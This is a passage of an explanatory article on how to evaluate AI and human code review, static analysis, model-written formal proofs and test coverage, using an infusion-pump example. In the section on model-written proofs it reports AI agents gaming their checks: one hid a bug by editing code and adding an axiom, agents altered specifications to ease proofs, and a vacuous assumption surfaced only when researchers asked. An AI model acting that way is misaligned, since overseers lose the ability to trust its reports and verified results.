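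CRBugBench can be used to check the size of this error. Suppose that human reviewers caught 500 of its 1,000 public bugs. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of those, or 398, and 64.2% of the other 500, or 321, for a total of 719. From the two lists alone, the estimated total would be 500 × 719 / 398, or about 903. The lists contain 821 different bugs, so the estimate implies that both reviews missed 82, but they actually missed 179, more than twice as many. The equal split between caught and escaped bugs comes partly from how Yang and colleagues built the benchmark, so the error in an ordinary project could be larger or smaller. This example also compares human reviewers with a model, and two models may miss more of the same bugs.

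The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on security and the other on calculations, their lists will hardly overlap, even if each is thorough in its own area. The estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small. If the reviewers in the first example shared 15 defects instead of 20, the estimated total would rise from 60 to 80, and the estimated number still undiscovered from 10 to 25. Before using the formula, a team has to remove false alarms and decide which differently worded comments describe the same defect. The estimate is best used as a warning to keep looking when it is high, since a low estimate is weak evidence that the code is clean.

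### Testing a reviewer on one's own code

Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build a benchmark from their own repositories. The procedure below adds seeded defects and a second reviewer to their method.

1. **Define a catch.** Before running anything, write down which defects count, how severe each one is, and what a comment has to say. A reasonable rule is that it must identify the faulty behaviour clearly enough for the author to fix it, and appear where someone would read it.

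2. **Collect real defects.** Search incidents, reverts and bug fixes, and trace each defect to the change that introduced it. Check these links by hand. The usual automatic method blames the last change to touch the faulty lines, which may only have tidied them. When Yang and colleagues had a model check 1,168 such links, only 736 survived.

3. **Add seeded defects.** Use them for dangerous failures that the history does not contain, such as a repeated dose or a test program that gives a model the wrong score. Someone who does not configure the reviewer should write them, and they should stay in an isolated copy of the repository so that none can merge.

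4. **Include correct changes.** Otherwise a reviewer that objects to everything will appear to have perfect recall. Shen and colleagues included 35 correct changes, which showed that medium effort made Haiku 5.5 reject seven of them, compared with two at low effort.

5. **Reproduce normal conditions.** Restore the repository to its state before the change merged, remove later history, and block access to the fix. Use the same model, instructions, effort level and reporting threshold as in daily work. Run each case several times, because one lucky catch does not show that the reviewer would find the defect again. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 reviews and no verdict changed, but even that leaves a possible rate of change of up to about 16%.

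6. **Check the scoring.** A model can compare the comments with the known defects, but people should check a sample. In CR-Bench, one model judge agreed with the majority of three experts on only 71.7% of 60 comments.

7. **Report severe misses separately.** *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) weights critical findings by 4, high by 2, medium by 1 and low by 0.5 in its overall score. Suppose a reviewer finds one of two critical defects and all ten minor ones. Its ordinary recall is 92%, but with these weights it falls to 69%. For safety-critical code, even a weighted average can hide too much, so the report should also describe every critical miss and give an upper limit on the miss rate for each important type of defect.

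8. **Keep checking in daily use.** Have a person review a random sample of changes without seeing the model's comments, including changes on which it made none. This can reveal kinds of defect that the test set lacks, and the two sets of findings can go into the capture-recapture formula.

Before switching to an updated model, the team should run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare which defects each finds, as well as the totals. Suppose the old model finds 140 of 200 defects and the new one finds 150, but only 130 are found by both. The new model has gained 20 and lost 10, and if the lost ones include repeated-dose defects, the update may be worse for the pump. Yang and colleagues found that some model upgrades with a net gain still lost up to 8.9%.

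The instructions need retesting too. Asking for more comprehensive findings raised Claude Opus 4.8's recall on escaped bugs by 6.0 percentage points but lowered Opus 5's by 1.8 points. A team that changes the instructions after studying its misses should confirm the improvement on a reserved set of cases that it did not use for tuning, and add newly discovered defects to that set.

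## What human reviewers catch, and how a model's review changes their reading

A team can also test its human reviewers with planted defects and compare their results with the model's. A model that misses a third of the defects may still do better than the people it would replace.

### How many planted defects people find

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in 12 small programs (75 to 528 lines) and asked 29 developers with professional experience to review them. Without AI, the reviewers reported a median of 50% of the planted issues, even though the median review took 37 minutes.

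The 50% figure covers all the planted issues, so it does not measure how many dangerous bugs reviewers catch. Most of the issues made the code harder to maintain, for example by duplicating part of it, and about a quarter to a third made it behave wrongly. The reviewers were also new to the programs, and people who know the code might do better. Even so, experienced reviewers missed half the issues in short programs under good conditions.

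People also seem to find fewer issues in longer code. After allowing for the type of issue and the reviewer's experience, the odds of finding an issue in a set of text utilities (426 lines in Python, 509 in Java) were about an eighth of those in a maze generator (75 and 164 lines). The programs differed in other ways, so length may not be the cause. But an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, which Tufano and colleagues summarise, also suggests that length matters. The 106 participants saw the files in a change in different orders, and were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. If a large change to an infusion pump's software has to include the dosing code, reviewers should see that code first.

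Experience had no detectable effect on whether Tufano's reviewers found an issue, but more experienced reviewers were more confident in their reviews. The sample is small, but a senior engineer's confidence is still weak evidence that a change is sound.

Reviewers often rush, though the effect on how many defects they find is harder to measure. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 41% of developers said they felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted at least that often. One interviewee said that code authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". Someone who spends ten minutes on a change will probably find less than Tufano's reviewers did in 37. Fagan's formal inspections guarded against rushing by assigning roles and setting aside time to prepare, and a team could still do both for its most dangerous code.

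### Reading with the model's findings in view

Tufano and colleagues also tested how starting from an AI review affects human reviewers. Reviewers started with no AI review, a review from GPT-4, or a complete list of the planted issues, which the researchers had written and presented as AI output. Each condition had 24 reviews.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
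| Planted issues reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually all |
| Issues of any kind per review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review, median | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5, average | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

People found about half of the planted issues, which were also the most serious ones, with or without GPT-4's review. The review contained 42% of these issues on average, so its readers added only about 8 percentage points. If they had found half independently and then added GPT-4's findings, they would have reported about 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58).

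This is probably because reviewers looked mainly at the code the model had commented on. In one program, three reviewers without AI raised eight issues in places where neither of the other two had commented. Three reviewers with GPT-4's review raised only three. Most of what GPT-4 added was minor. For example, it suggested explanatory comments for code that was already clear, but missed a bug that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

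The experiment was too small to settle how much an AI review helps or harms. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from halving the odds of finding an issue to doubling them. From a baseline of 50%, that is a detection rate between about 33% and 66%. Even the upper end is below the 71% that independent reading would have given.

Current models find far more than GPT-4 did, and the complete list gives some idea of how human review changes as models improve. Reviewers given that list accepted its findings and wrote better reports, but they saved no time because they still had to understand and check each comment. The increase in time shown in the table could be due to chance. Because the list included every planted issue, the experiment does not show how well reviewers would find what a model missed if it caught 80% of the defects but not the worst one, which is closer to the situation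 a team faces now.

Some kinds of help do seem to let reviewers find more bugs. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which existing comments helped 85 participants find particular types of bug they would otherwise have missed. In another, by Hanam and colleagues, 11 participants found more bugs, and found them faster, with a tool that showed which other parts of a program a change affected. The study was very small, but it suggests using a model to explain a change before asking it for a verdict. In Newman's survey, 79% of those describing their use of AI for review already used it to understand changes, while 46% had it generate comments and chose which to post.

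*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a later field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, which tested one tool that presented a review at the start and another that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference does not show that they found more defects that way, and starting with a review narrowed people's attention in Tufano's experiment.

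Tufano and colleagues recommend running the AI review only after the human reviewer has finished, while Newman's respondents most valued having authors or tools check a change before a colleague sees it. A team can do both if the author first fixes what the model finds, and a colleague then reads the corrected code and records any defects before opening the model's report. This takes longer than reviewing from the model's list, so it makes most sense for code such as the pump's dosing routine.

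### What a clean review is worth

A model's review can also mislead when it contains no comments. GitHub's *The executive's guide* warns that people may mistake a review with little feedback for comprehensive validation. In Tufano's experiment, one of GPT-4's reviews reported no issues in a Python stopwatch program that contained four planted ones.

The reassurance a clean review should give depends on recall. Let p be the share of changes that contain a serious defect, and r the probability that the reviewer reports the defect. If the reviewer never raises false alarms, the probability that a change with no comments is defective is:

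p × (1 − r) / (p × (1 − r) + 1 − p)

If 10% of changes contain a serious defect and a model catches 64.2% of them, as Claude Opus 5 did with escaped bugs in CRBugBench, a change that passes without comment has a 3.8% chance of being defective. With Claude Haiku 4.5's recall of 23%, the chance is 7.9%. Both figures assume that the model never flags a sound change. False alarms raise them, because fewer sound changes pass without comment and defective ones make up a larger share of those that do.

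If a human reviewer caught half of the remaining defects, the 3.8% would fall to about 2%. It stays at 3.8% if the reviewer approves the change just because the model found no problems, and the record then shows two reviews when there was only one. In Newman's survey, 46% of respondents said that after relying on AI, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. Developers offered helpful strategies for the other main difficulties with AI review, but none for this one. A team can at least measure the problem by giving its reviewers isolated copies of faulty changes that the model has passed.

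Reviewers may also relax as they get used to code written by AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The pull requests had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period. This pattern suggests declining scrutiny, but the approval rate would also rise if some reviewers had learned which objections were not worth raising.

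### Whether AI review lightens the load

Newman and colleagues measured whether developers had used AI for code review, whether they had seen AI review comments, and how often they did each. None of these four measures was linked to less difficulty keeping up with reviews, and using AI for review was weakly linked to more difficulty (a correlation of 0.16).

Yet 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Both results can be true if each review takes less time but there are many more reviews. People may also overestimate the time they save, since Tufano's experiment found no saving. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Older studies cited in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found 3.2 hours at Google and 6.4 in open-source projects, but the groups are too different to establish a trend.

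*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from the engineering analytics company Jellyfish to compare companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. In the August version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, coding agents increased pull requests by 23% but produced no statistically significant increase in finished work. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to review, which took longer and more often led to revisions.

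Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the figures from the November version, which covers 655 firms and data up to August 2026. After firms adopted agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
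| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff concludes that reviewers were reading more carefully and maintaining their standards, and withdraws an earlier claim that most teams had begun approving code with little scrutiny.

That conclusion is plausible but a little too favourable. Review labour rose by almost the same percentage as lines of code, so if the two estimates cover the same work, people spent about as much effort per line as before. Much of the longer time to approval was probably spent waiting. The number of bug reports stayed steady despite the extra code, which is encouraging, but bug reports miss silent faults, and the paper has no data on outages.

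Developers' accounts suggest that some of this reading is shallow. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and stands to gain if buyers think human review is failing. 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges. But 58% said they understood the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. A reviewer reading this way could miss the pump's repeated-dose fault, because the routine's intent is right and only a detail is wrong.

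### What a human reader adds

*The End of Code Review* argues that agents can now meet every goal of review more cheaply than people can. It also argues that requiring people to approve AI-written code delays delivery and provides only the appearance of assurance. Some companies are already moving away from human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied one that told its developers to double their output with AI. According to Newman and colleagues' summary of the study, the review load rose with output, and AI review largely replaced human review.

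The evidence supports the complaint about hurried approval. People miss a lot even when they take their time, and they add little when they read only what a model has flagged. This is also a reason to have people read fewer changes and read them properly, which requires deciding which changes can merge without human review. Approval times fall both when reviewers get better tools and when they stop reading, so faster approval is not by itself a good sign. The pressure to speed up is strong. In Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its current pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding.

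Human reviewers are worth keeping partly because they may know what a change is supposed to achieve when the model does not. In Newman's survey, 56% of developers agreed and 15% disagreed that they now spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. These figures don't measure how often they succeed. One interviewee described an AI-written fix to a mail product that solved the reported problem but broke how people normally viewed their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. Reviewers needed to know the product to see the fault, but having such people on the team did not guarantee that anyone would see it in time.

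People may also judge design better than models do, but the evidence is thin. *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning* (Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 146 pairs of code from before and after refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. ChatGPT 5-mini agreed with human reviewers on 91.8% of the pairs and Llama 4 Scout on 82.9%. However, the human reviewers' choice was always the refactored version, which always came second, so a program that always picked the second version would have scored 100%. The models made mistakes partly because they lacked context and focused on superficial style. Neither was a leading model, and neither saw the wider project, so the study is weak evidence of how well a stronger model with the whole repository would judge a design.

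Requiring someone to approve a change does not settle who is accountable for it. The LeadDev survey asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Only 14% named the person who approved the change, while 48% named the person who requested it. For the dosing code, a team should name the accountable person in advance and give them enough time to understand the change.

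That person also needs to know the code. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. Reviewing is one way people gain that familiarity, so a team that removes people from review may later have fewer who can do it well. Nobody yet knows how large this effect is. Only 8% of Newman's respondents had started reviewing after AI-written code became common, too few to show whether they are learning their codebases as well as earlier reviewers did.

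## Static analysis and formal proof beside the model

Human and model reviewers both judge code by reading it, so both can accept a fault that appears only for an unlikely input. Some static analysers can rule out a fault for every input. An analyser is sound for a given kind of fault if it reports every place where that fault could occur. If it reports nothing, the fault cannot occur, as long as the analyser's assumptions about the hardware and the surrounding system hold. To avoid missing faults, sound analysers also raise false alarms about code that is correct.

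### An array-bounds example

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in an Android audio driver. The driver has an array of 16 items, numbered 0 to 15. It takes a number from the user, rejects it if it is greater than 16, copies it into a variable n, and writes to items 1 to n − 1. If n is 16, the last write goes to item 15, so the check looks right. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers missed the bug.

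The user's number has 64 bits, but n has only 32, so copying it into n keeps only the lowest 32 bits. The check lets negative numbers through. The number −4,294,967,279 passes the check and becomes 17, so the driver writes to item 16, past the end of the array.

A sound analyser such as Frama-C/Eva does not have to think of that number, because it tracks every value a variable could hold:

1. Before the check, the user's number can be any 64-bit integer.
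2. After the check, it can be anything up to 16, including every negative number.
3. After the copy, n can be any 32-bit integer.
4. The driver might therefore write beyond item 15, so the analyser raises an alarm.

If the programmer also rejects negative numbers, n stays between 0 and 16 and the alarm disappears, which proves that the bug is gone. A model might find the same bug and explain it more clearly, but when it reports no bug, the code could still contain one.

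False alarms arise because the analyser may overestimate the possible values but must never underestimate them. Suppose a is between 0 and 15, b is 15 − a, and the program reads item a + b, which is always item 15. An analyser that tracks only the range of each variable calculates that a and b can each be as high as 15, so their sum could be 30, and raises an alarm.

Careful tuning can remove such false alarms. ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that Astrée, a sound analyser for C, reached zero false alarms on the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, write that Airbus has to reduce false alarms to zero for safety and industrial reasons.

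### What each kind of tool can express

| Kind of tool | What a clean result means | A pump fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coding-rule checker (MISRA C) | The code follows the rules checked | A tidy formula that doubles the dose |
| Bug finder (CodeQL, Infer) | The tool found none of the patterns it looks for | A repeated dose, if nobody wrote a rule for it |
| Sound analyser (Astrée, Frama-C/Eva) | The covered run-time errors cannot occur | A wrong dose calculated without any such error |
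| Machine-checked proof | The code meets its written specification | A dose limit that is wrong in the specification |

MISRA C restricts programmers to a safer subset of C. Among other things, it forbids functions that call themselves, which can exhaust a small device's memory. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) describes the companion rules for C++, which require code to follow every "required" rule before anyone can claim it conforms. The pump's repeated-dose routine could follow all of these rules.

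Bug finders look for suspicious patterns, such as user input that reaches a system command unchecked. Their designers accept some missed bugs in return for speed, but the tools can still raise many false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that over 95% of alarms were false when CodeQL and Infer checked large projects, such as the Linux kernel, for one kind of memory error.

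Teams can add their own analyser rules, within limits. *LLMSec-AV* (2026) sorts weaknesses in self-driving vehicle software into 18 classes and marks four that analyser rules cannot express, even in principle. It also describes an incomplete build that produced a CodeQL database covering only nine of the software units under test. CodeQL would have found almost nothing with that database. Before trusting a clean result, a team should check which files the analyser read.

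Machine learning infrastructure poses a further problem because it mixes languages. According to *Rise From The Ashes* (2026), most systems that combine models with analysers target programs in a single language, while deep learning frameworks mix Python, C++ and GPU code. A fault can lie in how an array passes from one language to another.

### What a model found in old system code

Libblockdev and UDisks, which manage disks on Linux, contain about 100,000 lines of C between them, and UDisks dates back to 2008. In early 2026 their maintainers had Claude Opus 4.6 review all of this code. The model reported 235 issues, none of them a serious security flaw, and the developers checked each one and fixed more than 200. The largest group was 41 resource-handling issues, mostly memory leaks. Another 27 were errors in spelling, grammar or documentation.

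The maintainers already used tests and static analysis, but they do not name the analysers. Many analysers can detect unreleased memory. Theirs may have missed these faults, or developers may have ignored the warnings. The case shows that a model can find real defects in mature code, but it is weak evidence that the model outperforms any particular analyser.

The maintainers also tested Claude on two known vulnerabilities, in which UDisks let ordinary users perform privileged operations without checking their permission. Two developers had missed both in review. Claude missed them in two general reviews and found them in a third, when asked about security. It pointed out that similar functions in the same file all checked permission.

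A general-purpose analyser has no rule requiring a permission check at that point. Once someone knows about the fault, they can write a rule requiring the check in every such function, and the analyser can apply it to every future change. This is a good way to divide the work, since the model found the fault on only one of three attempts.

### When a model sorts the alarms

The most common combination has a model decide which of the analyser's alarms are false. Du and colleagues tested this on 433 alarms from Tencent's advertising software, of which 105 were real bugs. Developers there spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm. The best method gives a model the conditions under which the suspicious code would run. Depending on the model, it removed 94–98% of the false alarms for at most 12 cents each, but it also dismissed 12–25% of the real bugs. Du and colleagues suggest that one version could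 replace a round of human review "without compromising reliability", which is too generous because that version dismissed 14% of the real bugs.

Results vary greatly between models. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on about 50 CodeQL alarms from real Java projects. In one agent framework, GPT-5 recognised 93.3% of the false alarms but dismissed two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. In the same framework, DeepSeek Chat dismissed no real vulnerabilities but recognised only 38.7% of the false alarms. In a separate test on C and C++ code, Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed one of 28 real vulnerabilities. That is a good result, but with so few cases the true rate of wrong dismissals could be as high as 16%.

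A sound analyser guarantees that its alarms include every possible fault of the kind it covers. Once a model dismisses some of those alarms, the remaining list is only as reliable as the model, because one wrong dismissal breaks the guarantee. Suppose 20 of 1,000 alarms are real and the model has a 5% chance of dismissing each real one, independently of the others. On average it will dismiss one real fault, and the chance that it dismisses at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

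If the model also removes 95% of the 980 false alarms, it saves 155 to 310 hours at Tencent's inspection times. At $100 an hour, that saves $15,500 to $31,000 for each fault lost. This is well worth it for a web application where a defect costs $500, but not for a pump where a defect costs at least $100,000.

### Making the analyser decide

In Li and colleagues' system, EVIDENT, the model helps the analyser but does not judge the alarms. Frama-C/Eva cannot analyse a whole Linux kernel precisely enough, so the model writes a harness, a small program that sets up and runs the code around one alarm, and Eva analyses the harness.

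The model could still hide a bug by writing a harness that is too narrow. In the audio driver, for example, the harness might limit user input to numbers from 0 to 16. Eva would then correctly find the harness safe even though the driver is not. EVIDENT therefore requires numeric inputs to cover their type's full range and checks that the harness reaches the suspicious line by the reported route. It dismisses an alarm only if these checks pass and Eva rules out the error.

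The researchers tested EVIDENT on 200 alarms from Android drivers, including 40 confirmed bugs. With GPT-5.5, it dismissed 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the bugs. Three systems that let GPT-5.5 decide dismissed 123 to 127 false alarms, but also 11 to 18 bugs. The lowest count, 11, came from OpenAI's Codex with instructions to prioritize avoiding missed bugs. Leaving the final decision to Eva also worked better than showing GPT-5.5 Eva's results and letting it decide, which dismissed four bugs and slightly fewer false alarms.

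Overall accuracy does not show this difference. EVIDENT scored 71.0%, below the 73.0–76.5% of the other three, because accuracy counts a lost bug and an unnecessary inspection equally. A team comparing such tools should ask for the two error rates separately.

The table applies the measured rates to the earlier example of 1,000 alarms. The Tencent rates come from different code, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

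| Who dismisses alarms | False alarms removed (of 980) | Real faults lost (of 20) | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 5% wrong dismissals (hypothetical) | 931 | 1 | 155–310 |
| Tencent's best method, Claude Opus 4 | 921 | 2.4 | 154–307 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, told to be careful | 753 | 5.5 | 126–251 |
| EVIDENT with GPT-5.5 | 625 | none observed | 104–208 |

Codex would save 21 to 43 more hours than EVIDENT but miss five or six more faults. EVIDENT missed none of the 40 bugs, but that doesn't guarantee it will catch every bug. The result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 7%, and Li and colleagues had debugged the harness checks on the same 200 alarms, though with a different model. The checks also cannot prove that a harness preserves every way of triggering the bug.

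For the pump, a model can rank and explain the alarms, but each dismissal should require either a proof from an analyser or a decision by a named engineer. A team can also correct the rules that cause false alarms. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reports that corrected rules for Java removed 409 of 500 false alarms and kept seven of eight real ones. A corrected rule can also miss real faults, but people can read and test it.

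A model can also rely too much on an analyser. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested models with analysis notes about C and C++ functions, some of them false. Notes that falsely reported a safety check as present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely reported a check as missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Having the model verify each note in a separate step recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model and produced a smaller, uncertain gain for another. Accurate notes barely helped, so a team should test whether adding analyser output improves its reviews.

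### When a model writes the specification

Proving more than the absence of run-time errors requires a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do. For the pump, one requirement might be that resuming after a pause delivers at most one dose. Writing specifications is slow, so researchers have tried using models to write them.

How often programs pass verification with model-written specifications depends heavily on the code. In *ConVer* (2026), 82–96% of a standard set of 45 programs passed, compared with only 33–50% of six programs that read security certificates and manipulate memory directly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026) found that specifications from simple rule-based generators verified more consistently than those from models. Such generators are probably the better choice for routine conditions such as array bounds.

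These success rates can be misleading, because a specification that repeats the code's mistake will also pass. If the model reads the pump's faulty routine and writes that every cycle delivers a dose, the verifier will confirm that it does. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,403 C programs, 903 of them wrong. The models received each program and its written requirement, but not whether the program was correct.

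Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that matched the requirement and exposed the fault. With GPT-5.5, 33 wrong programs (3.7%) passed verification, 27 of them because the specification followed the faulty code. About 75% of the correct programs failed verification, so failure was not very informative either. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have worsened the results.

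Having the model work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before it sees the code barely helped by itself. Across three models, successes on wrong programs rose from 676 to 680 out of 2,709 attempts. Someone who understands the pump therefore has to compare the specification with the requirement. This is still much less work than checking every path through the code.

### When a model writes the proof

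A program called a proof checker verifies every step of a machine-checked proof, so people do not need to trust whoever wrote it. This makes writing proofs an unusually safe task to give to a model, though it was difficult until recently. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models produced code with a valid proof for 82.2% of tasks in the language Dafny, but only 26.8% in Lean.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. Its 6,657 lines of code needed about 1.6 million lines of proof, and the project took 102 days. The proof covers the compiled program, so a compiler error could not invalidate it. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, including one that could make a new program run leftover instructions from an earlier one.

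The theorem limits what the system may output but does not require it to output anything. A similar theorem ruling out overdoses would hold for a pump that never delivered a dose. The system's theorem also does not rule out one program reading another's data, and it assumes that the model of the processor is correct, though Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in that model too.

The agents sometimes weakened what they were supposed to prove. One unknowingly hid a bug when it changed the operating system's code and added an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof. In another case, a theorem about surviving crashes assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it did not prove anything about recovering users' files. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work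 was finished.

A reviewer can skip the 1.6 million lines of proof, but has to read the theorem, the definitions it uses, every axiom and any change to the code. It helps to keep specifications in separate files that the agent writing the proof may not edit. When specifications and proofs shared a file, agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier.

Code outside the proof needs ordinary testing. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes an attack on a compression program that agents had written and proved correct. More than 105 million automated test runs found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found one in the software that runs Lean programs. They also found a crash in the program's archive reader, which had no proofs.

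The checker can also be wrong. The July 2026 release notes for Lean (2026) describe a bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted, even a false one. Lean's September release fixed three more soundness bugs that AI testing had found. Running a second, independent checker helps, although one proof could exploit bugs in both, according to the July notes.

Keeping a proof current also takes work. Each time the xv6 code changed, an agent needed several hours to repair the proofs. That is acceptable for a pump's dosing routine, which should rarely change, but it would be a heavy burden for training code that changes many times a day.

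## Test coverage and regression evidence

Most code has not been proven correct, so the main evidence that it works is that it passes its tests. A passing test shows only that the code gave the expected result for one input. To judge a test suite, a reviewer has to know which parts of the code the tests run, whether they would fail if the code were wrong, and where the expected results came from.

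### What the coverage criteria require

Suppose a pump may start a dose when the line is clear and either a scheduled dose is due or the patient has pressed a button. If A means that the line is clear, B that a dose is due and C that the patient has pressed the button, the rule is:

A and (B or C)

The whole expression is a decision, and A, B and C are its conditions. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, define several levels of coverage for such code:

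| Criterion | What the tests must do | Fewest tests for this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | 1 |
| Decision (branch) coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | 2 |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | 4 |
| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination of conditions | 8 |

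These four tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | Line clear (A) | Dose due (B) | Button pressed (C) | Dose starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A but give different outcomes, so they show that A alone can change the outcome. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFT and TFF show it for C.

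Aviation rules require modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical software. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2^n. Hayhurst and colleagues report that some airborne software contains decisions with more than 36 conditions. With 36, trying every combination at 100 tests per second would take about 22 years, but MC/DC might need only 37 tests. For such decisions, NASA's software handbook recommends first trying to rewrite the requirement so that it doesn't combine several conditions.

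MC/DC can still miss a dangerous fault. If a programmer forgets the brackets in the pump's rule, it means (A and B) or C in many languages. All four tests pass and also achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. But if the patient presses the button while the line is blocked, the pump tries to deliver a dose.

Replacing FTF with FFT (line blocked, no dose due, button pressed) would expose the fault. Both sets have four tests and achieve MC/DC on the correct rule, so MC/DC is no basis for choosing the new one. Someone working from the requirement would probably think of this case, because a blocked line should always prevent a dose. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that testers should derive tests from the requirements, then use coverage to find code that those tests did not run. Such code may point to a missing test, an undocumented requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

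### Why high coverage does not show that tests find faults

A test covers a line by running it, even if the test never checks the result. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied how well coverage predicts whether a set of tests detects faults. They drew 31,000 random sets from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, in fixed sizes from three tests upwards, and counted how many small planted faults each set detected.

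Test sets with higher coverage generally detected more faults, but largely because they contained more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was usually low to moderate. It fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero for Joda Time, a date library, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage did.

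Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the aviation requirement for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) may raise costs without improving quality. Their study is weak evidence for this, because few of the test suites came close to full coverage and all were sampled at random rather than chosen to cover each requirement. It is better evidence against coverage targets for ordinary software. Low coverage is still a useful warning, since tests cannot find a fault in code they never run.

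### Measuring detection with planted faults

Mutation testing measures detection more directly. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as "and" changed to "or". It runs the tests on every copy, and if any test fails, the tests have "killed" that mutant. The mutation score is:

mutants killed / mutants that behave differently from the original

The denominator excludes equivalent mutants, which always behave the same as the original code despite the change in their text. No tool can identify all of them, so scores are usually approximate. In the pump example, a mutant with the brackets moved would survive the first four tests, revealing the missing case.

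A test suite's mutation score can be much lower than its coverage. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) reports that tests updated by an earlier tool with GPT-4.1 ran 83% of the lines but killed only 57% of the mutants. Giving the model feedback about surviving mutants improved the tests.

The main drawback of mutation testing is the computing time it takes, since every mutant needs its own test run. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026) describes a tool that wasted much of this time. If the tool disabled a whole line and no test failed, that was enough to show that the line needed a better test, but the tool still tried every smaller alteration of the line.

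A good mutation score is hard to define. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) scored individual tests from Django, the data library pandas and a tool built by Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Leith undid the real code change that came with each test, 95–98% of the tests failed, as they should. Yet tests from the same projects killed only 45–53% of the mutants planted in the changed lines, so a score of 50% may be respectable for a single test. Reading the surviving mutants is more useful than setting a target score. If removing the pump's dose limit makes no test fail, the team needs another test, however high the overall score.

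### Meta's model-written tests

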